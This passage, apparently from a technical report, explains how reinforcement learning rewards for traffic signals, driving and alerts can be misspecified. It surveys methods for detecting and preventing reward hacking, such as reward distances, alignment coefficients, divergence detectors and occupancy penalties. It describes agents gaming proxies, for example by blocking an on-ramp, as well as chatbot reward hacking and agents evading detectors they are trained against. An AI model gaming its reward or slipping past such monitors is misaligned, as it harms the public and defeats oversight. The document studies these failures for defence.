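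One objection to such a large penalty is that an agent drives badly at the start of training, so it may learn never to move. Knox and colleagues suggest starting with either a policy that already drives reasonably well or a small penalty that rises to its full value as the agent improves.

Training software can also weaken a penalty that looks large enough. Knox's lecture slides, *How to Specify Aligned Reinforcement Learning Problems*, list reward clipping as a pitfall and give the example of +1 for arriving and −1,000,000 for a collision. Some algorithms clip every reward to a narrow range, such as −1 to 1, to keep training stable. The collision penalty then shrinks to 1 point, and driving has a higher expected reward than staying put as long as fewer than half of trips end in a crash. Designers should therefore check the reward the agent receives as well as the one they wrote.

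Knox and colleagues suggest choosing the penalty by expressing every outcome in money. The US Department of Transportation valued preventing one death at $11.6 million in 2020. Average driving causes about one death per 100 million miles, so those deaths cost roughly 12 cents a mile. An agent twice as dangerous as the average driver should therefore lose another 12 cents a mile, before counting injuries.

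### The same check for signals and alerts

A hypothetical signal reward subtracts 1 point for each minute a vehicle is delayed and 500 points for each collision at the junction. Suppose 2,000 vehicles an hour pass through, and a new timing plan saves each of them six seconds. The shorter delays add 200 points an hour, so the new plan scores higher than the old one even if it causes an extra collision every three hours.

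With ten busy hours a day, the plan saves drivers 730,000 minutes a year. If it caused just one extra collision a year, the collision penalty would have to exceed 730,000 points to rule it out. Nobody would defend a collision every three hours, but people could reasonably disagree about whether saving drivers 12,000 hours is worth one minor collision.

Suppose a flood-alert agent receives −1 for every alert and −20 for every flood without one. By the cost-loss rule, staying silent scores higher whenever the chance of a flood is below 5 per cent. Emergency managers can say whether they would stay silent at 4 per cent, which is an easier question than how many needless alerts are as bad as one missed flood.

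### Missing outcomes, loopholes and shaping

An outcome that the reward formula leaves out has zero value to the agent. A designer can look for gaps by comparing the formula with a list of everything the agent might affect. For driving, Knox and colleagues list progress, time, collisions, traffic law, fuel, wear on the car, the passengers' experience and the effects on everyone outside it. They judged that all ten rewards they examined left out at least one of these, though they call this judgement highly subjective. A list for a traffic signal would include people waiting to cross and cars queueing beyond the last detector.

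A designer can test for a loophole by taking an episode with some undesirable behaviour, changing it just enough to remove that behaviour, and comparing the total rewards of the two versions. If the original scores higher, the reward function encourages the behaviour. For example, if a reward function adds points for progress towards the destination but subtracts none for moving away, an agent can exploit it by driving in circles.

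Knox and colleagues found no such blatant loopholes in the published driving rewards, perhaps because researchers had adjusted the formulas until the obvious ones disappeared. All eight groups that described their design process had used trial and error. In a later survey reported by Knox, 92 per cent of 24 reinforcement learning experts had done the same for their latest reward. Knox and colleagues treat trial and error as a warning sign, because a reward tuned to one algorithm may fail with another or after longer training. Their other warning signs are counting the same outcome twice and publishing an incomplete description of the reward.

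Reward shaping adds points for behaviour the designer expects to lead to good results, usually to speed up learning. Knox and colleagues found shaping in 13 of the 19 papers. One reward penalised lane changes, which would discourage a car from moving away from a pedestrian. Another encouraged a racing car to stay near the centre of the track, and its designers acknowledged that this kept the car from taking the best line.

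A safe form of shaping has existed since 1999. The designer picks any function Φ that gives each situation a value, such as minus the distance left to travel, and adds γΦ(next situation) − Φ(current situation) to every reward. Over a long episode nearly all of these terms cancel:

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + … = −Φ(s₀)

The agent can't change the starting situation, s₀, so the ranking of policies stays the same. Driving in circles no longer earns extra reward, because the shaping rewards around a loop cancel out. If episodes can end early, Φ must be zero wherever they end. Eight of the ten reconstructed rewards included shaping, but none of those eight papers discussed this kind of guarantee.

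### Distances between reward functions

These checks compare a few trips at a time. Some researchers have instead tried to measure the whole difference between two rewards with a single number. Two rewards can give very different values and still rank every policy in the same order, so subtracting one from the other doesn't work.

Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, proposed a distance called EPIC that removes the harmless differences before comparing. To remove safe shaping, it replaces the reward R for moving from situation s to situation s′ by action a with

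R(s, a, s′) + average of [γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)]

The capital letters stand for situations and actions drawn at random. Any shaping in R appears in both the first term and the average, with opposite signs, and cancels. EPIC then calculates the correlation, ρ, between the two adjusted rewards over a sample of transitions, which are single steps from one situation to the next. The distance is

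D = √((1 − ρ)/2)

It runs from 0 for equivalent rewards to 1 for opposite ones. Correlation ignores scale and constant shifts.

Gleave and colleagues prove that a small distance limits how much true reward is lost by training on the proxy:

loss ≤ 16 × K × (typical size of the true reward) × D / (1 − γ)

K is the largest factor by which an optimal policy for either reward makes any transition more likely than it is in the sample. Suppose every true reward is 1 or −1 and the discount factor is 0.99. No policy can then lose more than 200 points, so the formula's limit of 1,600 × K × D is useful only if it is below 200. This requires D to be below 0.125 when K is 1, its minimum, and below 0.00125 when K is 100. If the best policy for the proxy blocks a ramp but the sample contains no blocked ramps, no value of K is large enough and the guarantee doesn't apply.

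Gleave and colleagues built a reward to expose this weakness. In a simulated maze, their "Mirage" reward equals the true reward everywhere except around one distant spot, where it is higher than at the real goal. They measured Mirage's distance from the true reward using random movements, an expert's movements and a mixture of the two, and then trained agents on Mirage.

| Reward | Distance, random runs | Distance, expert runs | Distance, mixed runs | True reward after training |
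|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | −5.2 |
| Learned from labelled examples | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.03 | −5.5 |
| Mirage | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.40 | −30.4 |

On random or expert runs, the Mirage reward looked closer to the true reward than the learned reward, yet it produced a far worse agent. The expert had no reason to go near the false goal, and random movement rarely got that far. Mixing expert and random moves revealed the problem because the expert moves often took the agent around the wall and the random moves then took it off the usual path.

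*STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) introduces a family of distances between reward functions. A STARC distance is zero exactly when two rewards rank all policies in the same order. If the distance is small, no policy change that raises the proxy reward can lose much of the true reward, relative to the true reward's full range, and if it is large, some such change loses a lot. EPIC guarantees neither. In small random environments, across 49,152 pairs of rewards, the correlation between distance and actual loss was 0.86 for a STARC distance and 0.78 for EPIC.

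In theory, this solves the problem of the missing blocked ramp, because the bound covers every policy in the environment. But in any large simulator, designers have to estimate the distance from samples. When Skalse and colleagues did this for a simulated robot arm, they got about 0.9 for two equivalent rewards, whose true distance is zero. The other rewards still came out in the expected order, so the estimate could help designers choose between candidates, but it could not show that a candidate was safe.

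*Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (Nyanhongo, Henrique and Santos, 2025) argues that STARC distances are hard to compute in large environments, although Skalse and colleagues describe them as easy to compute. STARC needs an estimate of future reward from every situation, which can take about as much computing as training an agent. EPIC doesn't need that estimate, but it does need a sample that covers most transitions. On a grid of 10 by 10 squares, there are at least 10,000 conceivable transitions, but an agent that moves one square at a time can make fewer than 400. EPIC's averages include the impossible ones, such as a car jumping across a junction. A reward learned from data gives inaccurate values for transitions unlike those in its training data, according to *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022).

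More fundamentally, all these methods need a true reward for comparison, which Gleave and colleagues say is rarely available outside benchmarks. A city that could write one down would usually train the agent on it. The main exception is a true reward that is hard to learn from, like the one for low emissions at a traffic signal. Measuring the distance between rewards could then help the designer choose the closest substitute that an agent can learn from.

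When there is no true reward to compare against, Gleave and colleagues suggest grouping rewards learned by different methods, since a result that several methods agree on is more likely to be right. Agreement is less reassuring for rewards that people write by hand, because formulas that all ignore pedestrians could still form a tight group.

### Agreement with human rankings

People who can't write down a true reward can often say which of two episodes they prefer. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, use such judgements to calculate a trajectory alignment coefficient, where a trajectory is the record of one episode. It compares the reward's ranking of each pair with a person's:

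coefficient = (P − Q) / √((P + Q + X)(P + Q + Y))

P is the number of pairs on which the two rankings agree, and Q is the number on which they disagree. X is the number of pairs tied only in the reward's ranking, and Y is the number tied only in the person's. The result is 1 for complete agreement and −1 for complete disagreement.

In their driving example, a successful trip earns 10, staying parked 0 and a crash −50. A gamble with a 90 per cent chance of success and a 10 per cent chance of a crash earns 4 on average, so the reward ranks it above staying parked, whereas most people would rank it below. The two rankings agree on the other five pairs, so the coefficient is (5 − 1)/6 = 0.67. This looks fairly good, but the one disagreement is about whether to accept a crash on one trip in ten. The coefficient gives every pair equal weight, so a designer also needs to check the disagreements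 themselves.

Muslimani and colleagues asked 11 reinforcement learning practitioners to choose between pairs of rewards for a small grid world in which an agent looks for food and water. All of them could see a ranking of 12 episodes. They chose the reward that trained the better agent 65 per cent of the time without the coefficient, 93 per cent with it, and 95 per cent when they also had a chart of the disagreements. But the ranking came from the task's scoring formula, which stood in for a human expert, so it contained none of the mistakes a person might make.

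In *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026) set a harder task and used a real person's judgements. Eleven practitioners adjusted eight reward weights for a simulated spacecraft, using an expert's preferences between pairs of video clips. Agents trained on the rewards from the six people who had the coefficient landed on the pad 63 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent for the five who didn't. Results varied widely within these small groups. People with the coefficient also reported a workload 30 per cent lower, though they still changed the weights 44 times on average.

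Agents trained on the simulator's standard reward landed on the pad 100 per cent of the time, so even the guided participants' rewards fell well short of what was possible. When a program chose the weights automatically to maximise a smoothed version of the coefficient, agents landed on the pad 70 per cent of the time, about as often as with the guided participants' rewards but without the manual work.

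The number of judgements a designer needs depends on the task. In the grid world, coefficients from 12 episodes closely matched those from 1,200. Ma, Subramanian and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo*, tested the coefficient on rewards that a language model had written for a racing game. There, it took about 100 comparisons before the coefficient predicted clearly better than chance which trained agents would be preferred. A traffic department could manage this, because ranking 15 episodes from best to worst yields 105 pairs. The episodes should all start from the same traffic, because otherwise even safe shaping can change the coefficient.

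### Adding extreme trips

A designer tests a reward on a supplied set of episodes, but training searches for the episodes that score highest. Skalse and colleagues warn that a reward learned from data can therefore pass every test and still fail once an agent optimises it.

Suppose a designer ranks 12 ordinary episodes of motorway traffic from best to worst, and ranking them by average speed gives the same order. The two rankings agree on all 66 pairs of episodes, so the rank correlation coefficient is 1. The designer then adds an episode in which a ramp is permanently blocked. It has the highest average speed, but the designer ranks it last. The rankings now disagree on 12 of 78 pairs, and the coefficient falls to (66 − 12)/78 = 0.69.

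If the designer had started with 100 ordinary episodes, the same addition would have lowered the coefficient only to 0.96. Collecting more ordinary episodes can therefore hide the problem. It is safer to keep the extreme episodes in a separate list and require the reward to rank each one below normal operation.

A designer can invent test episodes by taking each term in the reward and asking how to improve it if nothing else mattered. Keeping cars off the road would raise average speed, and issuing an alert every day would raise the count of opened alerts. None of this requires a trained agent. In a traffic simulator, for example, a short script can hold a car on the ramp or keep a side street's light red.

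The designer should then run the same script for twice as long. On the blocked ramp, average speed would stay the same, which shows that the reward doesn't limit how long a driver can be stuck. The same test would expose a waiting-time penalty that stops growing after 200 seconds.

Designers can also get unusual episodes in ways that depend less on their imagination. Gleave and colleagues recommend broad coverage of plausible transitions, which they got by mixing expert and random behaviour. Muslimani and colleagues used agents partly trained on various other rewards. A designer could extend this idea by training a small agent on each term of the reward separately and adding its episodes to the ranking. However, small agents can miss a loophole that larger ones find, as happened on the on-ramp.

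## Detecting divergence in a trained agent

A designer can test a reward function only on behaviour that somebody thought to include. After training, the designer can also run the agent in a simulator and compare it with a base policy, also called a trusted policy, such as the city's existing signal controller or ordinary human driving. This comparison doesn't require knowing the true reward, but it assumes that an agent exploiting a flaw in its proxy reward will behave unusually.

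### The Polynomaly benchmark

Pan and colleagues built a benchmark called Polynomaly to test how well this works. It contains agents trained on flawed rewards in their traffic and pandemic simulations. One of the researchers labelled each agent acceptable or problematic by comparing true rewards. Each task has between 10 and 23 labelled agents. A detector receives a trusted agent and an unfamiliar one, without the label or the true reward, and scores how abnormal the unfamiliar agent is.

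The detectors compare the probabilities that the two agents give to each action, using one of two standard formulas, the Jensen–Shannon divergence or the Hellinger distance. Both are zero when the probabilities are identical and largest when the agents never choose the same action. The score for a run is either the average distance or the difference between the largest and smallest distances.

The benchmark measures detectors by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. This is the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen problematic agent a higher score than a randomly chosen acceptable one. Guessing achieves an AUROC of 50 per cent, and a perfect detector achieves 100 per cent.

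On the bottleneck task, the best AUROC was 88.9 per cent, so the detector ranked eight in nine pairs correctly. On the on-ramp task with average speed as the reward, three measures scored between 52.7 and 71.4 per cent. That task's seven problematic and 16 acceptable agents make 112 pairs. The weakest measure ranked 59 of them correctly, only three more than guessing would on average. The best ranked 80 correctly, and guessing would do as well about one time in 17.

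The range of the Hellinger distance was the best measure on the on-ramp task but the worst on the bottleneck, at 74.1 per cent. A likely reason is that a blocked ramp involves a large difference in a few places, which an average over the whole run dilutes. A designer who doesn't know how the reward is flawed can't tell which measure to choose.

Even a detector with a good AUROC can raise more false alarms than correct ones. Suppose a city checks 1,000 new signal policies, of which 20 hack their reward. A detector that catches 80 per cent of those 20 and wrongly flags 10 per cent of the others raises 16 correct alarms and 98 false ones. That many false alarms would be tolerable if an engineer could resolve each one by watching a few simulated runs, but not if each delayed a new timing plan by a month.

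### Similar actions can lead to different situations

Comparing actions can miss a small change that has a large effect over time. Suppose the trusted controller has a 5 per cent chance each second of giving a green light to a car waiting on a side street, and the trained agent has a 0.5 per cent chance. In any one second, both will very likely keep the light red, and their chances of turning it green differ by only 4.5 percentage points. But the average wait is 20 seconds under the trusted controller and 200 seconds under the agent.

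If the next car arrives 20 seconds after the last one leaves, somebody is waiting on the side street 50 per cent of the time under the trusted controller and 91 per cent of the time under the agent. The occupancy measure records how often each situation occurs, so a detector based on it would pick up this difference, which barely shows in a comparison of single decisions.

Laidlaw and colleagues found a similar case in their simulation of diabetes treatment, where the proxy reward favours saving money on insulin. One agent's doses were close to the base policy's, but slightly more often low. Over time, however, the patient's glucose moved far outside the healthy range.

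They also prove that this weakness doesn't depend on the formula for comparing actions. For any measure in a broad family, however it is scaled, there is an environment where an agent's proxy reward rises by more than the penalty for its unusual actions while its true reward falls below the base policy's. As in the side-street example, the agent in the proof doubles a small probability of moving to a worse situation, from which it never returns.

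The two kinds of distance are equal when actions don't affect later situations. Chatbot training usually treats each answer as a single action with no later situation, which may be why penalties on action differences work well there. Heat alerts are close to this case, except that each alert affects the remaining budget and how people respond to later alerts. A traffic signal is much further from it because every green light changes the queues at the next decision.

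### How much improvement the distance guarantees

Laidlaw and colleagues turned the occupancy comparison into a lower bound on the change in true reward:

[J_true(π) − J_true(base)] / σ_true ≥ (1/r) × { [J_proxy(π) − J_proxy(base)] / σ_proxy − √((1 − r²) × χ²) }

The symbols have the following meanings:

- π is the trained agent's policy, and "base" is the base policy.
- J_true and J_proxy are a policy's average true and proxy reward per decision, with later decisions discounted.
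- σ_true and σ_proxy are the standard deviations of the two rewards over the situations and actions that occur under the base policy. Dividing by them puts both changes on a common scale.
- r is the correlation between the two rewards under the base policy, and must be positive.
- χ², the chi-squared divergence, measures how far the agent's occupancy measure is from the base policy's.

The divergence is

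χ² = the sum over all situations s and actions a of [η_π(s, a) − η_base(s, a)]² / η_base(s, a)

where η is the occupancy measure, scaled here so that all its entries add up to 1. Because the base policy's frequency is in the denominator, even a modest increase in something the base policy rarely does makes χ² large. In the side-street example, comparing how often a car is waiting gives a divergence of 0.67. Applying the same formula to the two light choices while a car waits gives only 0.04.

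Suppose the correlation is 0.6 and the agent's proxy reward is one standard deviation above the base policy's. Then 1 − r² is 0.64. With a divergence of 1, the true reward must rise by at least

(1 − √(0.64 × 1)) / 0.6 = 0.33

standard deviations. With a divergence of 4, the same calculation gives

(1 − √(0.64 × 4)) / 0.6 = −1

so the bound guarantees no improvement at all. The true reward could have fallen by as much as one standard deviation, or it could have risen.

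A designer can therefore use the bound as a test. The guarantee is positive only when the divergence is less than the square of the proxy gain divided by 1 − r². For a proxy gain of one standard deviation, the limits are:

| Correlation under the base policy | Improvement guaranteed if χ² is below |
|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.10 |
| 0.6 | 1.56 |
| 0.9 | 5.26 |

Liu and colleagues prove that a proxy gain of one standard deviation requires a divergence of at least 1. At a correlation of 0.3, an agent with that gain can therefore pass only if its divergence is close to this minimum.

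The invented agent that issued an alert every day fails the test. Its proxy reward was 1.53 standard deviations higher than the human forecasters', and the correlation between proxy and true reward was 0.66. The share of days that were mild but had an alert rose from 10 per cent under the forecasters to 80 per cent under the agent, which makes the divergence 5.6. These figures give a lower bound of −0.37 standard deviations on the change in true reward. The agent's true reward was in fact 0.34 standard deviations lower than the forecasters'.

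Liu and colleagues also derived a tighter bound. If g is the proxy gain in standard deviations, the true gain is at least

r × g − √(1 − r²) × √(χ² − g²)

With a correlation of 0.6, a proxy gain of 1 and a divergence of 1, the tighter bound guarantees a true gain of 0.6 instead of 0.33. For the alert agent it gives −0.34, which is exactly the fall that occurred. Both bounds become positive at the same divergence, so an agent that passes one test also passes the other. The tighter bound is more useful for estimating the minimum improvement.

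### Estimating the distance

A junction can have billions of combinations of queue lengths and signal states, too many to count visits to each one. Laidlaw and colleagues instead train a second neural network, called a discriminator, to distinguish the agent's records from the base policy's. If a combination is nine times as common under the agent, a well-trained discriminator gives odds of nine to one that a record of it came from the agent. Subtracting 1 from these ratios and averaging over the agent's own records gives the divergence.

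In the diabetes simulation, the network's estimates matched the exact values well. But Liu and colleagues later found that the original method trained the discriminator too little, so the traffic agents still spent about 0.04 per cent of their time in situations that the base policy seemed never to reach. Training the discriminator more thoroughly roughly halved this share.

The bound doesn't apply to an agent that enters such situations at all, even for that share of time, and nothing limits how bad they are. In the pandemic and diabetes simulations, Liu and colleagues detected no unfamiliar situations under any method. They suspect this was partly because the discriminator couldn't recognise rare events.

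The error that their theory allows in the estimated ratios shrinks only with the fourth root of the sample size, so halving it takes 16 times as many records. A simulator can supply that many for a traffic signal. They are harder to get for a flood-warning agent, because its most important situations may appear only a few times in decades of data.

### Restraining the agent during training

The same quantity can keep an agent from hacking in the first place. Laidlaw and colleagues train the agent to maximise

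J_proxy(π) − λ × √χ²

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. Their theory recommends λ = σ_proxy × √(1 − r²), so a proxy that is less well correlated with the true reward needs a stronger penalty. In each round of training, the method collects runs from both policies, updates the discriminator, and subtracts a penalty from the agent's reward wherever it behaves in ways that are rare under the base policy. The agent then trains on the adjusted rewards.

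On the on-ramp task, where the base policy again imitates human driving, the median true rewards were:

| Policy | True reward (thousands) |
|---|---|
| Base policy | −2.28 |
| Trained on average speed, no penalty | −57.38 |
| Trained on average speed, penalty on unusual actions | −1.29 |
| Trained on average speed, penalty on unusual occupancy | −1.15 |
| Trained on the true reward | −0.93 |

With the occupancy penalty, an agent trained on a badly flawed proxy achieved 84 per cent of the improvement possible with the true reward. With the action penalty it achieved 73 per cent, so the theoretical weakness of comparing actions made little difference on this task. That weakness mattered more in the pandemic and diabetes simulations, where penalising unusual occupancy improved on the base policy but penalising unusual actions did not.

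The choice of the chi-squared divergence also matters. Chatbot developers usually penalise the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which grows only with the logarithm of how unusual a behaviour is. If an agent spends 1 per cent of its time on something that the base policy does 0.01 per cent of the time, this adds about 1 to the chi-squared divergence but only about 0.05 to the Kullback–Leibler divergence. On the on-ramp task, the best results with the two penalties were similar, at −1.15 and −1.25.

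All these results use the penalty strength that gave the best true reward, which a city couldn't measure during training. When Laidlaw and colleagues made the occupancy penalty four times weaker, the true reward dropped to −54.35, almost as bad as with no penalty. When they made it five times stronger, the true reward was −1.85, still better than human-like driving.

The stronger setting is also the one recommended under the theory for a proxy that has almost no correlation with the true reward. A designer who is unsure of the correlation can therefore assume a low value, which gives up some of the improvement but is much safer than assuming a high value, at least on this task. In the pandemic simulation, the agent trained with the strongest occupancy penalty performed almost the same as the base policy, so caution can also mean gaining nothing from training.

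### When nobody knows the correlation

Liu and colleagues suggest calculating a confidence interval for the correlation and using its lower end if people can measure the true reward for a sample of the base policy's behaviour. With 100 independent measurements and an observed correlation of 0.6, the 95 per cent interval runs from about 0.46 to 0.71. Using 0.46 instead of 0.6 reduces the largest acceptable divergence from 1.56 to 1.27 for a proxy gain of one standard deviation. Successive seconds of traffic are far from independent, so a city would need measurements from many separate days.

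When a reward is learned from data, its error gives another way to estimate its correlation with the true reward. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that the correlation is at least 0.9 if the learned reward's average squared error is at most 10 per cent of the true reward's variance under the base policy. But the error has to be measured on the base policy's behaviour, and training changes the agent's behaviour. *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* proves that, because of this change, a learned reward can have a low test error and still produce a poor policy. The paper finds that similar problems remain when training penalises departures from a base policy.

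Liu and colleagues deal with uncertainty about the true reward by training against the worst case. Among all rewards with a given correlation to the proxy, they find the one on which the current agent does worst, train the agent to do better on it, and repeat. They calculate the worst reward with a formula instead of searching for it.

On the on-ramp task, this improved the worst-case score from about −19,600 under the original occupancy penalty to −268, where the base policy scores 0. The cost was a lower score on the actual true reward, −750 compared with −666. Both were better than the base policy's −1,004. (These figures use a different scale from the table above.)

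A worst case of −268 is still far below human-like driving, partly because the set of possible rewards includes ones no city would want. The researchers therefore tried a version in which the true reward has to be a weighted sum of known quantities, such as speed, acceleration and the gaps between cars. An agent trained this way had a worst-case score of 0.20, slightly better than the base policy. But the guarantee held only while the designers' list of quantities was right. When the researchers replaced speed with commute time, which the agent's training had left out, the score fell to −0.12.

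The weighted version can also help an engineer diagnose a trained agent. For the agent trained against the widest set of rewards, the most damaging weights fell almost entirely on the gaps between cars. An engineer could then check how closely that agent follows other vehicles.

Robust training is designed for cases where the true reward is unknown, but its success depends heavily on the assumed correlation, which is also unknown. Liu and colleagues tried nine values from 0.1 to 0.9 on the on-ramp task, and the agents beat the base policy's true reward only at 0.3 and 0.4. They found one of these two values by comparing worst-case scores, which doesn't require the true reward. Agents trained with the original occupancy penalty, converted to the same nine settings, beat the base policy at seven.

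### Useful strategies also look suspicious

Distance from a base policy measures how unusual an agent's behavior is, but a better way of controlling traffic may be just as unusual as a harmful one. In earlier simulations, automated cars that stopped briefly near a bottleneck let more traffic through, but human drivers rarely do this. A detector based on distance from human driving would give such an agent a high score, and a strong penalty on that distance would stop it from learning the strategy.

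Laidlaw and colleagues prove that their bound can't always detect an improvement. For any correlation between 0 and 1, they construct an environment in which no policy gets a positive guarantee, even though some policy beats the base policy on both rewards while doing only things the base policy sometimes does. They also construct environments in which maximising the bound leads to the best possible policy. We can't tell from the theory in advance which of these environments a real junction resembles.

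The choice of base policy therefore limits what an agent can achieve. If a city's old controller serves side streets badly, an agent that serves them well will look abnormal. One response is to mix records from several trusted policies, such as the old controller, a well-tuned conventional one and the decisions of experienced signal engineers. This makes more kinds of good behaviour look normal, but it does the same for each policy's mistakes, so the engineer has to remove records of failures that the agent shouldn't copy.

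An alarm is best treated as a reason to look at particular situations. The discriminator's ratios show which situations the agent visits much more often than the trusted policy does. If cars standing on a ramp for ten minutes are 1,000 times as common as before, for example, an engineer can judge without a formula whether that is an improvement.

### Discounting rewards that are uncertain

Another approach is to detect where the reward itself seems unreliable. In *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking*, Singha (2026) trains several networks to predict the value of each action and measures how much their predictions differ. The method also measures disagreement among people who rate the agent's behaviour, though the experiments used three simulated annotators in place of people. The agent gives the reward less weight where either kind of disagreement is large.

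Singha reports up to 93.6 per cent fewer incidents of reward hacking in small grid worlds and with simulated walking and hopping robots. The method kept safety violations close to zero even with 10 to 30 per cent random noise in the ratings. It doesn't require a base policy, so it could allow a useful new strategy that a distance penalty would suppress.

The approach assumes that uncertainty is highest where the reward is most wrong. This is reasonable for a reward learned from limited data, such as the estimated effect of a heat alert on a rare kind of day. It is less convincing for average speed, which a simulator calculates exactly. After an agent has blocked a ramp in thousands of episodes, the value networks should all predict a high score for doing so. Human raters would help only if they rated the blocked ramp itself, and they would then probably agree that it was bad. Disagreement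 would be low among both the networks and the raters, even though the proxy was badly wrong.

### Finding when hacking begins

Designers sometimes have a second measure that is closer to the true reward but too slow or expensive to use throughout training. They can calculate both measures at regular intervals and look for the point where the biased training measure keeps rising but the second does not.

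This method suits language models because developers often score a model's answers with another model, and they can use a small one for training and a larger one for checking. Laidlaw and colleagues did this with a chatbot, using a 70-million-parameter model as the proxy reward and an 8-billion-parameter model as the true reward. When they trained the chatbot on the small model without a penalty, its score from the larger model fell from 16.37 to 9.16, and it eventually wrote nonsense.

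In this invented traffic example, the gap between the proxy and a cleaner measure shows where the change occurs. The proxy is average speed at the detectors, and the cleaner measure is door-to-door journey time for a sample of simulated drivers. Both columns give the improvement over the old controller in standard deviations.

| Hours of training | Improvement in average speed | Improvement in journey time | Gap |
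|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 200 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| 300 | 1.2 | 1.0 | 0.2 |
| 400 | 1.5 | 0.7 | 0.8 |
| 500 | 1.9 | −0.5 | 2.4 |

The agent does worse than the old controller only at 500 hours, but the gap widens sharply between 300 and 400. An engineer who saved a copy of the agent at each interval could go back to the 300-hour copy and examine what changed afterwards. The engineer would first need to repeat the measurements with fresh traffic, because noise alone can produce a small gap.

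This method shows when divergence begins more precisely than distance from the base policy does, because that distance also grows while the agent is really improving. It can still miss an abrupt change between two checks, such as a switch from merging to stopping on the ramp. It also depends on the second measure having different flaws from the first. For example, journey times for completed trips only would leave out stranded drivers, just as average speed does.

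### Whether a detector survives being trained against

Once a detector's score affects training, it becomes part of what the agent optimises. The agent might avoid the harmful behaviour, or it might find a version that the detector doesn't recognise. Pan and colleagues warn that a detector used in this way has to keep working when the agent is, in effect, optimised to evade it. Polynomaly doesn't test this, because its agents were trained without a detector.

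The occupancy penalty gives some indirect evidence, because its discriminator is a detector that the agent trains against. The method retrains the discriminator in every round so that it can respond to new behaviour, and this was enough to prevent the blocked ramp in simulation. But the agents still made some visits to unfamiliar situations, which Liu and colleagues traced to an undertrained discriminator. These visits show that training can exploit a detector that falls behind. A detector fixed throughout training would probably do worse.

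Discarding agents that fail a check can create the same pressure as a penalty in the reward. Suppose 90 of 100 training runs produce an agent that hacks its reward, and the detector misclassifies 10 per cent of both hacking and acceptable agents. Nine hacking agents and nine acceptable ones then pass. If the team retrains until an agent passes, it has an even chance of deploying one that hacks its reward, although the detector is right 90 per cent of the time. The remedy is to change the reward after repeated failures instead of retraining from a new random start.

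A city can also keep one detector out of training and use it only for a final check. The second measure in the traffic example needs to be kept out of training too. Laidlaw and colleagues found that even their larger language model could be hacked with enough training, so a cleaner reward stays reliable only while the agent isn't trained on it.

### From simulated ramps to real junctions

All the traffic results for these detectors and penalties come from simulation, but some of what they need is easy to get for a real road. A city usually has a working controller to serve as the base policy, and can run it in the same simulator as the new agent with the same pattern of demand. If demand differed, a detector might respond to roadworks or a school holiday instead of a change in the agent.

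The harder requirement is a complete record of the situation, because the bound assumes that the true reward depends only on the situations and actions being compared. The signal agent that Kwesiga and colleagues trained, for example, receives no information about pedestrians. If it made people wait much longer to cross but kept the pattern of cars and signal phases close to the old one, a distance calculated from its eighteen inputs would barely change. Engineers should therefore compare the two policies using everything the simulator can record, including quantities that the agent never receives. If the simulator doesn't include pedestrians, even a perfect estimate of the occupancy measure can't show how the new policy would affect them.

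## Checking outcomes in systems already running

Once an agent controls a real road, its operators can count outcomes that no simulator produces, such as crashes. The fullest record comes from Interstate 24 near Nashville, where reinforcement learning agents have set speed limits since March 2024. Their reward does not include crashes, so crash counts provide an independent check on whether the agents serve the public. Several teams have counted crashes there, with conflicting results.

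### What the speed-limit agents maximise

The system has 67 controllers, one for each overhead sign, along 17 miles of motorway in both directions. All use the same policy. Every 30 seconds, each controller sets a speed limit of 30, 40, 50, 60 or 70 mph. They run in turn, starting with the sign furthest down the road, so each controller can use the limit drivers will meet next.

Zhang, Quinones-Grueiro and colleagues (2023), in *MARVEL*, define the reward as a weighted sum:

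reward = 0.2 × adaptability + 0.3 × safety + 0.5 × mobility

- Adaptability is −10 if traffic is moving at 35 mph or less and the sign shows anything other than 30. Otherwise it is zero.
- Safety depends on the step between neighbouring signs. If a sign shows a limit more than 10 mph above the next one down the road, the term is −2 for every 10 mph of difference. Most steps that slow drivers down gradually earn a positive reward.
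- Mobility is (e^(v/70) − 1) / (e − 1), where v is the speed of nearby traffic in mph, capped at 70. It is 0 when traffic is stationary and 1 at 70 mph.

If traffic is moving at 30 mph and the next sign shows 30, a controller that shows 60 receives a reward of 0.2 × (−10) + 0.3 × (−6) + 0.5 × 0.31 = −3.6. If it shows 30, it receives about 0.16.

The safety term in the reward covers the pattern of speed limits on the signs. A crash affects the reward only by slowing traffic near a sensor, so a fatal crash counts the same as an ordinary rush-hour queue if the speeds are the same. Half of the reward's weight is on average speed. In simulation, an agent rewarded for average speed blocked an on-ramp. The agents here have less scope to exploit this measure because they can only change the speed limits on signs.

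The agents in *MARVEL*, which set variable speed limits, trained on a simulated seven-mile stretch where 5 per cent of drivers obeyed the signs, because the researchers expected low compliance around Nashville. The researchers then tested the policy on 17 simulated miles and judged safety by how much speeds differed between neighbouring sensors. For a test in which half of the drivers obeyed, *MARVEL* reports a 63.4 per cent improvement in safety over having no variable limits, and a 58.6 per cent improvement in mobility over the rule-based controller then in use. In the test with 5 per cent compliance, the longest queue was 14 per cent shorter than under that controller, but 29 per cent longer than with no variable limits.

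### Masks, guards and a trial run

The safety term in the reward discourages large changes in speed limit from one sign to the next but can't prevent them, and the agents sometimes made such changes in simulation. On the real road, software therefore removes the forbidden choices before a controller picks. If the next sign shows 40, the controller can't choose 60 or 70.

Three "safety guards" then correct the choice where necessary. One lowers any limit above the legal maximum for that stretch. Another removes isolated jumps, so successive signs that would have shown 30, 60 and 50 show 30, 50 and 50. The third keeps posted limits close to the speed of traffic. If a controller picks 30 while traffic is moving at 44 and the next sign shows 50, drivers see 50.

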